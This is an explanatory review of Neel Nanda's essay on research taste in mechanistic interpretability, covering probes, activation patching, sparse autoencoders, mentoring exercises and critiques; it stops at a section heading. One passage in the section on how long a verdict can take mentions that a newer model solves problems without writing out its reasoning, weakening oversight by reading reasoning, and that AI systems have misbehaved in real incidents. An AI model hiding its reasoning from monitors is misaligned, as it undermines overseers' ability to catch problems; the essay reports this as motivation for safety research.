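# Neel Nanda on understanding and cultivating research taste

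## What is the essay, and what does a reader need to know first?

*My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste* is a spring 2025 essay by Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind. It is about research taste, the judgement that guides a researcher through a project's open-ended decisions. Nanda thinks that researchers mostly learn their taste, though talent matters and people often talk about taste as a mystical gift. In his view, the learning is slow because months can pass before anyone finds out whether a decision was good, but newcomers can speed it up. Much of the essay is advice on how to do that.

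### Nanda and his readers

Nanda leads DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models through their internals. His title is Staff Research Scientist, according to the page *Neel Nanda* from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established mentors. According to *About Me*, on his website, he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent the following year on internships in AI safety. He has no doctorate. Before DeepMind, he worked on language models at the AI company Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and also did independent research.

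Nanda was 26 and had been in the field for about four years when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, interviewed him in 2025. He had joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later. He puts his fast rise down mostly to luck. He entered a tiny field just before it grew, and in such a field a person can soon rank among the most experienced without being especially good. His career therefore doesn't prove that taste comes quickly to people who go about it the right way.

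Nanda's mentoring is a better basis for the essay. He reports in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) that he had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and MATS now puts the figure at about 60 scholars. So he has watched many people start out, get attached to bad ideas and sometimes let them go. But the essay does not compare people who followed its advice with people who did not, and Nanda warns that his whole account of research reflects his own experience and may not carry over to others.

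Nanda writes for people entering mechanistic interpretability, and hopes his advice will also help in any empirical science with short feedback loops. The length of a feedback loop is the time between making a decision and learning whether it was a good one. He considers short loops one of his field's big advantages over the rest of machine learning, because an interpretability researcher can often try an idea on an existing model and see a result the same day. A biologist who waits months for each result would have to adapt the advice a good deal.

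### The sequence, and the post that is missing

The essay is the third post in a sequence that Nanda published on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, and on related forums. The first post, which gives the sequence its name, is dated 26 April 2025 and divides research into stages. The second, *My Research Process: Key Mindsets*, followed a day later. The essay on taste came out between 27 April and 12 May, when Nanda published the fourth post.

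At the end of the essay, Nanda announced that a post on ideation, or how to choose a research problem, was coming soon, and he linked to a draft of the whole sequence for impatient readers. But as of March 2026, the sequence page of *How I Think About My Research Process* lists four posts, and the fourth is Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML (machine learning) Papers* (2025). A finished post on choosing a problem seems never to have appeared. The gap matters a little because choosing a problem is the decision most people have in mind when they talk about taste, and feedback on it takes longest. The published sequence covers it mostly through a few lines in the first post and the essay's general advice.

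Nanda credits Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, as co-author of both the first post and the essay. For the first post, he says he gave the model a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens of his old blog posts (a token is a word or a piece of one). The views are his, but it would be unwise to read much into the exact wording of any one sentence.

### Some machine learning

Nanda compares acquiring research taste to training a neural network, so a reader needs a little of that vocabulary.

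A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts with more or less random values, runs the network on examples, called training data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs.

In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, called a label. A photograph of a cat, for instance, might be labelled "cat". The training procedure compares the network's guess with the label and adjusts the weights to bring the guess closer to it. In reinforcement learning, the network instead takes actions and receives a score, sometimes only after a long series of them. If a chess program loses after forty moves, the score doesn't show which move was bad. A labelled example is therefore usually much easier to learn from than a finished game.

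Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from each example. A learner who needs a hundred examples to reach a given level of skill is far more sample-efficient than one who needs ten thousand. This matters most when examples are scarce or hard to get, as they are for a researcher who finishes one or two projects a year.

### Some interpretability

The essay's examples come from work on language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens can be words, pieces of words, or special markers of structure, such as the point where a user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. The activations depend on the text, while the network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Mechanistic interpretability uses both weights and activations to work out what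 a model computes and how.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether the user wrote in French. This is supervised learning, with the activations as examples and "French" or "not French" as labels. If the probe also does well on text not used in training, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

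Activation patching tests whether particular activations inside a model affect its output. Researchers run the model on two different prompts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and look at the output. If the output changes to fit the prompt that the activations came from, those activations help cause the output. If nothing changes, the model was probably getting its information from somewhere else, though it may also hold a second copy of that information.

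The remaining two terms, superposition and sparse autoencoder (SAE), are related. Early researchers who looked at single neurons in a network found many that responded to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, an image model's neuron that reacted to cats' faces but also to the front ends of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads the concepts over overlapping groups of neurons, so looking at a single neuron reveals very little. An SAE is a second network that researchers train in an attempt to separate these concepts. It rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of parts drawn from a large stock, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each part will correspond to one thing a person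 can recognise.

When Nanda wrote the essay, he listed superposition among the key results a newcomer should know, but it is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the field's early work, and that flaws in the model's architecture had made its late layers look incoherent. With ordinary improvements to the design, at the same size and with the same training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis, and a result about one image model does not show that the same is true of language models. If the wider argument holds up, though, some of the field's work on SAEs tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

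*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's own team also changed course over the preceding year, from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. He now also accepts methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The essay dates from the middle of this shift, and its lists of techniques reflect that period.

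### The four stages of a project

Nanda divides research into four stages, which are ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. He doesn't treat them as a strict order, and expects people to go back a stage when something turns out to be wrong. The stages matter for the essay because taste, as he defines it, applies to all four. One of his examples, about chat models, covers exploration and understanding, and extends easily to the other two.

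The aim of ideation is to choose a problem. This can take a long search, or five minutes if a mentor provides one. Suppose a newcomer settles on the question of what changes inside a language model when its developers fine-tune it for chat, which means training it further so that it answers a user instead of just continuing a text. This is a vague research question, but Nanda doesn't mind. For a first project or two, he recommends relying on a mentor and reading only a few key papers. Someone without a mentor can repeat the work in an existing paper and extend it.

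The next stage is exploration, which aims to gain information. The newcomer has no hypothesis yet, so they run many quick experiments, such as feeding the model all sorts of prompts or plotting activations before and after fine-tuning, and keep a document of the most striking results. They might find that activations at the special token that ends the user's message vary a lot between prompts, even though the token is always the same. That would suggest a more specific question about where the model stores information from the message. Nanda writes that most of the work of exploration is often finding the right question, after which a precise hypothesis is fairly easy to state. He thinks junior researchers get stuck here because they believe they are already in the next stage. They expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither.

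The understanding stage begins once a researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. In Nanda's example, the hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in that special token. The aim is now to find enough evidence to be convinced either way. He does not spell out the experiments, but the tools above could be used for some. A probe on the token's activations could show whether the topic of the message is recoverable from them. A careful researcher would train the same probe on an ordinary token nearby, such as the last full stop in the message. If it does equally well there, the topic is not stored specially in the first token. The researcher could then patch the token's activations from a prompt about cooking into a run on a prompt about tax law and see whether the reply drifts towards food.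 If it does, the model is reading from the token. If the probe succeeds but the patch does nothing, the summary may exist without the model relying on it, which is a less exciting finding. Nanda's ideal experiment separates several plausible hypotheses in this way and is also practical to run, though he admits that researchers rarely reach this ideal.

The last stage, distillation, aims to compress the findings into a short, rigorous truth that other people can take in. For the chat project, this might be the single claim that, in the models tested, the closing token carries the topic of the user's message and replacing its activations changes the reply. Nanda thinks readers will remember no more than a few claims, so there is little point in making more. The evidence has to meet a higher standard than before because it must now persuade a sceptical outsider. For our newcomer, that could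 mean testing more models and using randomly chosen prompts. Writing also exposes gaps in the researcher's understanding. Nanda repeats a common anecdote that people did not really understand their project until they wrote it up, and he usually tells the people he mentors to start writing about a month before a conference deadline.

### Three mindsets

The second post adds three habits of mind that researchers should keep at every stage. Truth-seeking means trying to prove one's own results wrong, since many apparent insights are false. Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because they lack this scepticism. Prioritisation means choosing the steps that best serve the aim of the current stage, since there are far more possible steps than anyone has time for. Moving fast means keeping feedback loops short and acting on a best guess when nobody can know the right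 next step.

Nanda leads into the essay through the habit of prioritisation. He thinks anyone can get better at it just by regularly stopping to ask whether there is something better to do, but he says that being really good at it takes research taste.

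## What does Nanda mean by research taste?

For Nanda, research taste comes into every research decision that has no obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose, whether an odd result deserves another day's work, and whether a planned experiment will settle anything. It includes gut feeling, but also reasoning from an explicit theory and coming up with new ideas.

Others use the term more narrowly. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defined taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. He thought it was hard to develop because testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Nanda's definition also covers choosing experiments, where feedback comes much faster. He calls judgement about small decisions with quick feedback "tactical taste", and judgement about large ones, such as which problem to work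 on, "strategic taste".

Nanda defines taste this broadly because he thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, and getting better at one part of research often helps with the others. Some of the benefit comes from knowledge. Someone who learns that a probe can find information the model never uses will design better experiments and be quicker to spot a proposed project that relies on probes alone. But Nanda also says that taste often translates poorly from other fields, and he expects strategic taste to develop more slowly than tactical taste. So he probably means a skill that is general only within a field.

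The definition also affects how plausible his main claim is, that people mostly learn their taste. People plainly get better at experiments with practice, so the claim is easy to believe about them. A sceptic could accept this and still think that the ability to spot great problems is innate.

Nanda has since moved closer to Olah's usage. In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, he describes coming up with good research ideas as the core of taste and lists it as a skill with a feedback loop of months. He lists designing experiments separately, among the skills with faster feedback. He also advises beginners to ignore taste for now. That advice fits the narrower meaning better, because even a week of experiments requires the small judgement calls that the essay counts as taste.

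### What taste decides, and how it feels

When choosing a problem, a researcher uses taste to judge whether it is interesting and whether they could make progress on it. This is the most visible part of taste, but it is the only stage for which Nanda doesn't describe what a good or bad choice feels like.

Suppose the newcomer studying chat models has made thirty plots while exploring, and one looks odd. They have to decide whether it is a clue or noise, and how long to pursue it. Nanda says he feels visceral excitement or boredom at such moments, and flinches away from anything messy or ugly. He tends to get excited about unexpected structure, results that suggest further experiments, and anything connected to a deep curiosity of his.

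The flinch may not always be a good guide. In one of the suggestions Olah collected from other people, the physicist Michael Nielsen noted that people naturally shy away from a messy field, although the mess may mean nobody has found the simplifying ideas yet. Nielsen was talking about whole fields and Nanda about his reactions within a project, but a researcher who always avoided mess would miss some good opportunities in both cases.

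In the understanding stage, the useful feeling is unease, for example when Nanda wants to believe a beautiful hypothesis but it feels unstable. He tries to find the source of the feeling, asks what he would expect to see if the suspected flaw were real, and designs an experiment to check. A good experiment feels clean to him and he would trust its results, while with a bad one he can still think of many other explanations.

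Excitement can help a researcher decide where to look, but it is less helpful by this point. Nanda warns in the September guide that most true results are not exciting but a fair number of false ones are, so an exciting result is more likely than usual to be wrong.

When Nanda writes up a project, he feels impatient with length and unnecessary detail, and cuts until he can't cut more without losing something important. If he has cut too much, he feels he has missed an opportunity because an exciting thread is gone.

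All of this comes from one experienced researcher's introspection. A beginner may feel just as strongly about the wrong things, so it helps to know what Nanda thinks his own feelings are based on.

### The ingredients of taste

Nanda lists four ingredients, which are intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture of the field, and conviction.

Intuition is the quick gut sense that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. It is what most people mean by taste, and it develops slowly, through repeated exposure and feedback. When Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a network, he mostly means training intuition. He says his own recommendations based on intuition have "a decent hit rate", but he gives no figure.

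A conceptual framework is the knowledge a researcher can reason with explicitly. In interpretability, it includes how a transformer (the design behind most language models) works, the field's main results, what each technique can and can't reveal, and related subjects such as linear algebra. Nanda thinks this knowledge is crucial in his field because there is no standard method that a newcomer could memorise and apply. He is less sure how much it matters elsewhere. With a good framework, a researcher can work out why a project would succeed or fail before starting it. The framework can also explain a gut feeling or give grounds for overruling it, as when a newcomer feels sure that a successful probe is conclusive.

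The strategic picture is an understanding of which problems matter, what people have already tried, and what would count as a new contribution. For Nanda, much of this is about which work would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, turn out better. A scientist driven by curiosity could ask instead which advances would make many others possible. Nanda doesn't want researchers to force themselves to do important work that bores them. He hopes that thinking enough about the big picture will lead them to find important things exciting. Olah had the same hope, and thought that people are a lot less effective when they work on problems that don't excite them.

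These ingredients affect one another. Knowing more about transformers sharpens a researcher's hunches about them, and running experiments improves both the knowledge and the hunches. A sense of what matters in the field helps direct conviction towards something worthwhile.

### Does conviction belong on the list?

Conviction is enough confidence in a research direction to keep going through setbacks. Nanda includes it because research always involves them. Someone who has made twenty-nine dull plots may be an hour away from an interesting one, but will stop without some faith in the project. He adds that taste often leads to conviction, because an idea that feels exciting and important is also motivating.

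But if conviction is a result of taste, it is odd to call it an ingredient. Intuition, knowledge and a strategic picture can all improve a decision, while conviction only makes a researcher stick to one, good or bad. Nanda says people generally acquire conviction far sooner than correct intuitions, and he has seen this in many of those he mentors. He also calls conviction more a matter of personality and preference, which fits poorly with an account of taste as something people mostly learn. His September guide lists only the other three as ingredients of taste, though he still mentions there that taste makes conviction in good directions possible.

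Still, researchers have some reason to be stubborn. In the discussion of Olah's post, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that people had initially dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. If good new ideas often look bad to other people, a researcher who gives in to every objection will never finish one. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since researchers whose stubbornness led nowhere have less reason to talk about it.

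Nanda also sees some value in misplaced conviction, since an overconfident beginner may get more research done. He thinks that watching an exciting idea fail in unexpected ways is generally the best route to calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Learning this way is slow if every failure takes six months, but much faster with the one-to-five-day practice projects he recommends in the guide.

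Conviction is probably best seen as useful to a researcher but separate from their judgement. Knowing when to give it up does take judgement, and Nanda's ideal of "strategic conviction" is largely about that. The researcher adopts a confident frame of mind to keep up momentum, but regularly steps back to look at the project as a sceptic would, and is willing to abandon it if the evidence turns against it. It makes sense to do these at separate times, because it is hard to get through a dull week while questioning the project every hour. But Nanda doesn't say in the essay how often to step back, or how much contrary evidence should be enough to stop.

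Nanda, Smith and colleagues filled in some of this about seven months later. For projects led by curiosity, they recommend setting a fixed period of free exploration in advance, and they aim for two weeks themselves. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task, a concrete test that would show progress towards their real goal. If they can't find one, they should move on or allow themselves at most one more fixed period. Ideally, they also talk to someone outside the project, who has less reason to want it to continue. These rules make up for some of the judgement that most researchers don't have yet. The DeepMind team considers it reasonable for Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic to follow them less closely, partly because that team has great research taste.

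### How long a verdict can take

A two-week limit helps little with the largest decisions, such as which approach a whole team should pursue. Nanda's own changes of mind show that it can take a long time to find out whether such a decision was right.

Nanda used to be very excited about fully reverse-engineering models, which means explaining everything a network computes in terms a person can follow. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like a possible way to do this, and if they worked on any activation, they would make much of the rest of interpretability far easier. His team spent much of 2024 on them.

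Nanda, Smith and colleagues say that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 Anthropic paper on SAEs, the team learned little about whether this would work. The problem was that they measured progress by how closely an SAE could reproduce the original activations while using only a few parts at a time. They found designs that scored better, but a perfect score seemed out of reach, and it was unclear what a somewhat better score meant for anyone who wanted to use an SAE.

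The team learned far more by trying SAEs on specific tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE parts would cope better with unfamiliar data because it would be easier to interpret, but it mostly didn't. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. But when researchers already knew what they were looking for, building a dataset for the purpose worked better. The team decided to give SAEs a lower priority.

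In September 2025, Nanda called incremental work on SAEs, including papers he had been involved in, a fad that was nearly over. He also wrote that the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model seemed "basically doomed". He argued that models appear to have some high-level structure that people can understand, along with a very long tail of niche heuristics. Researchers can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not if they want a guarantee about what a model will do. Wiblin called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" in the introduction to his interview with Nanda. Nanda and his team were a little more cautious in December, writing that they couldn't rule out success with more time and investment.

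The original bet may still have been a good one, since Nanda thinks the early work made some sense when SAEs might have transformed the field. Strategic taste is even harder to learn because good bets can fail, so a researcher can wait a year for a result and still not know whether their judgement was at fault.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson still described SAEs as a valuable tool in June 2026. Historically, the team aimed above all to fully understand neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that this had changed substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

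Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, which somebody has to investigate. A team could find both reasons persuasive and still believe full understanding is possible, so the change supports Nanda's priorities more than his pessimism.

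Cammarata, the critic of superposition, is much more optimistic about the larger aim and thinks the field's prospects may be far better than he had feared. He says researchers misread the early evidence, including some of his own. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. If he is right, he and Olah, two of the field's pioneers, misjudged an important result, and he took about seven years to discover the mistake.

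He also thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models without training an SAE first. In early audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata warns that the new one depends on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone could reasonably count that as one job or several.

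Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some support from outside Goodfire. They tested whether ordinary neurons in open models could be useful for safety without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Nanda's team now judges methods by their performance on useful tasks, and by that standard these results are respectable but not a breakthrough. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work and expects at least some of it to transfer, but notes that nobody can tell whether the techniques apply to AI companies' models with non-public designs.

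The dispute is still open, and both men could be partly right. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know how they all work together, so Nanda's long tail of heuristics could exist even in a network whose neurons are all easy to interpret. But if Cammarata's hypothesis holds for the largest language models, Nanda will look wise to have cut back on SAEs but too quick to reach his verdict on reverse engineering.

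## How does he say a newcomer can learn it?

If every lesson took as long as the one about SAEs, a researcher would get only a few dozen in a career. Most of Nanda's advice to newcomers is about how to get more lessons and learn more from each one.

### Training a person like a network

Nanda compares intuition to a neural network. It starts out badly set up, so a beginner's hunches aren't very reliable, and it improves with many varied, high-quality examples. In research, an example is a decision plus what the researcher later learns about it. He told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to train one's intuitions to predict how research questions will turn out. There isn't really a science of this, so researchers rely on intuition, though arguments and evidence often support it.

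But the examples come slowly, especially for the biggest decisions. In the interview, Nanda estimated that feedback takes days to weeks for an experiment's design, weeks or perhaps months for a direction within a project, and months for the choice of project.

Nanda compares a newcomer to a network trained on too little data, and recommends both finding more data and improving sample efficiency. He likens doing research to slow reinforcement learning, because a researcher makes a long series of decisions and may get one result at the end. Asking a mentor provides supervised data, because each question gets an answer straight away. Papers are "offline data", a record of other people's decisions that the newcomer can study but not influence.

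A person can ask for the reason behind a label, a big advantage that the analogy leaves out. A network in supervised learning gets only the label. Suppose a mentor prefers experiment B to experiment A because A would give the same result whichever hypothesis was true. The learner can use that reason to judge the next fifty experiments. Much of Nanda's advice is about collecting reasons like this, and they are why a few hundred examples might be enough to teach a person something useful.

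### Learning more from each decision

Nanda first recommends writing down predictions. Before starting on an idea, the learner notes what they expect to happen and why they think the idea is good, then compares these notes with the result. Without a written record, it is easy to believe they saw the result coming. They would also need to note how sure they were to check their calibration. If they are well calibrated, about sixteen of twenty predictions they were 80 per cent sure of should come true.

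The same habit works for whole projects. Preetum Nakkiran, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests writing a proposal of a few pages before committing a month or more to a project. The proposal explains why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what the researcher expects to find. Other people then comment on it.

Nanda also recommends keeping a research log to refer to when looking back. He suggests spending at least an hour on a post-mortem, even after a project of a few days, and says weekly reviews can be great for this too. The learner asks what worked, what surprised them, what they would do differently, and how the result changes their picture of the field.

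To develop taste, the most useful question to ask about a result is whether it came from luck, execution or judgement. Suppose the newcomer studying chat models predicts that a probe on the closing token will find the topic of the user's message, and the probe fails. They may have formatted the model's special tokens wrongly, which is easy to miss. That would be a failure of execution, and the hunch could still be right. If the code was fine and the model stores the topic somewhere else, the hunch was wrong, and they should ask whether anything could have warned them. If the probe instead works on the first model they try but fails on the next four, the early success was probably luck.

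Beginners often get this wrong because they are assessing their own work with the same judgement they are trying to improve, so someone else's opinion helps.

### Borrowing a mentor's judgement

Nanda thinks having a mentor may speed up learning more than anything else, partly because a mentor can share good judgement in little time. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight new people roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. Most of the work on a project is writing code, and he has no time to write it for them and often doesn't read it. But he needs only a few minutes to help them decide what to do next, and they would find it hard to match his judgement on their own.

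To learn from these meetings, the newcomer lists questions beforehand and predicts the mentor's answer to each, with the reasoning. When an answer surprises them, they try to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. If the mentor raises something they hadn't thought to ask about, they ask where the thought came from.

Nanda also advises newcomers to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed, which he calls one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. Suppose a newcomer expected the mentor to recommend a second probe, but the mentor recommends activation patching. The newcomer says, "So probes are unreliable." The mentor replies that the first probe was fine, but a second one still couldn't show whether the model uses the information. If the newcomer had only nodded, they would have gone on believing that probes are unreliable.

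Nanda's September guide has a similar exercise for choosing problems. The learner spends at least an hour writing down at least 20 research ideas, then asks a mentor to rate them. Before looking at the mentor's ratings, the learner privately scores every idea out of ten. They then talk with the mentor about why any scores differ a lot. For the best few ideas, Nanda suggests asking questions such as what success would look like and how surprising it would be to work for a month and find nothing interesting.

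Nanda credits Olah as an inspiration for his exercises, and this one closely resembles the first in *Research Taste Exercises*. In Olah's version, a mentor rates the learner's ideas from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any disagreements after the learner has had time to reflect. Nanda's main addition is that the learner commits to a score first, so they can't persuade themselves later that they agreed all along.

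Olah acknowledged that a mentor's rating is generally worse feedback than the result of trying the idea, but said a learner can get orders of magnitude more of it. He didn't claim much evidence for his exercises. He thought that doing things like this had helped improve his own taste, and that the exercises had also helped the occasional person he mentored or managed.

Some of Olah's other exercises need no mentor. He tells researchers to pay attention when someone else tries an idea they once had, and to compare the result with what they expected. A person who brainstorms a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people will test some of the rest. Seeing someone else publish the idea can be uncomfortable, but the result is better feedback than a mentor's guess because somebody has done the work. Olah also suggests asking researchers how they pick their problems,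 and reading histories of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

### Practising on papers

Papers are the easiest examples to get. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, then stopping to predict which methods the authors used and what they found. The learner then reads on and asks why the authors' choices differed from those predictions and what else they could have tried. In the first post of the sequence, he also suggests finding the experiment that the main claim depends on and working out how someone might have thought of it.

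Nanda warns that published papers are a biased sample. Researchers mostly publish ideas that worked, so someone who learned only from papers could judge every idea promising and rarely see evidence to the contrary. Papers are probably better for learning how to design an experiment than for learning which ideas will fail.

Many papers are also wrong. Nanda says that even great papers have flaws, though beginners often assume the authors had a good reason for everything they did. In September 2025, he was sure that at least one paper he had co-authored in the past year or two was substantially false. So when a reader's prediction doesn't match a paper, the prediction may be right. He treats looking for flaws as an exercise in itself, and ideally the learner would rerun the experiments to check.

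### What to learn first

In the September guide, Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to get feedback on them. These are the main ones.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
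| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

He recommends learning them in roughly this order. Feedback on recognising bad ideas comes in weeks, while feedback on having good ones takes months, so newcomers can expect to become useful critics of their own ideas some time before those ideas get good.

Nanda's programme starts with at most a month on the basics. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and at the end of each they drop the project unless it looks really promising. The projects they keep can grow into full-length research.

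Nanda advises beginners to ignore taste at first. They can get by without it in ways he calls cheating, such as borrowing a mentor's problem or checking a known result about how language models refuse requests on a different model. He gives this advice partly because taste is much faster to learn with a mentor, and many beginners don't have one yet. He also thinks that skills that are quicker to learn provide a better base for learning taste later. This makes sense, because someone who can't reliably debug an experiment can't tell whether it failed because of a bad idea or a bug.

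The short projects also provide more examples. A newcomer can fit between four and 20 projects of the length Nanda recommends into four weeks (20 working days). Many researchers don't finish that many in a year.

But seeing how a three-day project turns out may not teach anyone much about choosing a one-year project. A learner who only does short projects could come to prefer ideas that produce quick results. Andy Matuschak, whom Olah also quotes, describes the related mistake of rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it looks feasible. He finds that waiting often leads to a deeper version of the idea. Nanda's habit of dropping most projects is sensible for beginners who get too attached to them, but they will eventually also need practice at staying with a hard problem.

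### An illustration with numbers

Nanda cares so much about mentors because they can give a newcomer many more examples to learn from than projects alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, a newcomer who finishes four projects a year gets four verdicts on their choice of problem. If they also meet a mentor 48 times a year and predict the answers to five questions at each meeting, they get another 240 examples, 60 times as many.

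The 240 examples are not as good as the 4, even if every question is about which problem to choose. They record what the mentor thinks, and the mentor may be wrong. To see how much this matters, take questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an idea is worth trying. Let *m* be the probability that the mentor is right, and *a* the probability that the learner gives the same answer as the mentor. The learner can be right in two ways, by agreeing with the mentor when the mentor is right or by disagreeing when the mentor is wrong. If the learner is equally likely to agree in both cases, then

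P(learner is right) = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

Suppose a mentor is right 70 per cent of the time. A beginner who agrees with the mentor only half the time is right half the time. If practice raises the agreement to 90 per cent, the learner is right 66 per cent of the time (0.63 + 0.03), and may get there without waiting for a single project to finish. But even a learner who imitates the mentor perfectly is right only 70 per cent of the time. If the mentor is right only 40 per cent of the time, practice makes the learner worse than someone guessing at random.

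The formula assumes that the learner disagrees at random. Suppose the mentor gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the learner disagrees on ten. If the mentor was wrong on all ten, the learner gets 80 right. If the mentor was right on all ten, the learner gets only 60. So a learner can do better than their mentor, but only by knowing when to disagree. That is a good reason to learn the mentor's reasoning as well as the answers, since someone who knows the reason for a piece of advice is more likely to notice when it doesn't apply.

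### Is it a mistake to imitate a mentor?

Some researchers think newcomers should listen to their mentors less. Szegedy, who blamed most of his errors on his mentors' criticisms, argues in *Research Taste Exercises* that a research idea generally has to be ahead of everyone else's or defy conventional wisdom. He thinks the second takes less skill but more courage. A student who has learned to predict a mentor's every answer will struggle to do either.

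Sergey Gorbunov, a computer scientist, goes further. His only advice on taste to graduate students is not to listen to established researchers, because they have their own agendas and ways of thinking. He jokes that students could apply this to his own advice. He sees graduate school as the only place where people can try and fail as often as they need to, and wants students to use it to work on unusual problems.

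Nanda's record partly supports this objection. A newcomer who had learned to predict his answers perfectly in early 2024 would probably have been very excited about SAEs. If they had copied only his conclusions, they could not have seen the problem before he did. A mentor with dozens of students can pass the same mistake on to all of them.

Olah replied to Szegedy by citing survivorship bias and differences in scientific maturity. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive. Gorbunov's plan also has the problem of slow feedback. At four projects a year, a student who learned only from their own failures and successes would have seen 20 outcomes by the end of a five-year doctorate.

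Some of Olah's exercises help protect against copying too much. He asks researchers how their own taste and their community's taste have been wrong over the last few years. He also tells them to find a neighbouring school of research with very different taste and state the strongest version of its view. A student who had done this in 2024 might at least have known the best arguments against SAEs.

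Nanda concedes to the critics that many mentors aren't great researchers, and may have bad taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. Even a good mentor usually knows much less about a particular project than the person working on it. He thinks this knowledge can be enough for a junior researcher to make better decisions than a very senior one, and he tells people to feel free to depart from a mentor's advice. In the example, the learner's disagreements should be better than random on questions that depend on knowing the project well.

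Choosing which mentor to copy is harder, because a beginner doesn't yet have the taste to recognise good taste. Nanda advises talking privately to a supervisor's current students before joining. They can tell a newcomer whether the supervisor makes time for students and treats them well. But they may have learned their own taste from the supervisor, so they are not ideal judges of the supervisor's taste.

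In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the same analogy to argue for moving on from imitation. He explains that copying good solutions is useful at first because it gets a model to the point where it solves some problems. Once the model can make reasonable attempts, it generally learns better from their results, since its strengths differ from those of the people it was copying. Wei thinks people should make the same change. Nanda would probably agree, since he recommends mimicking a mentor mainly as a faster way to start.

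A learner who keeps written predictions can tell when to start trusting their own judgement over the mentor's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the learner should switch once they have been right in more than half of their disagreements on that kind of question. This will probably happen with experiments long before it happens with whole projects.

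## Does the evidence support him?

Nanda bases his advice on experience and reports no test of it. To test it properly, researchers would need to give some newcomers his exercises and others ordinary training, then see several years later which group had chosen better projects. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from studies of narrower questions, such as when intuition improves with practice and whether experienced researchers can tell which ideas will work.

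### When intuition deserves trust

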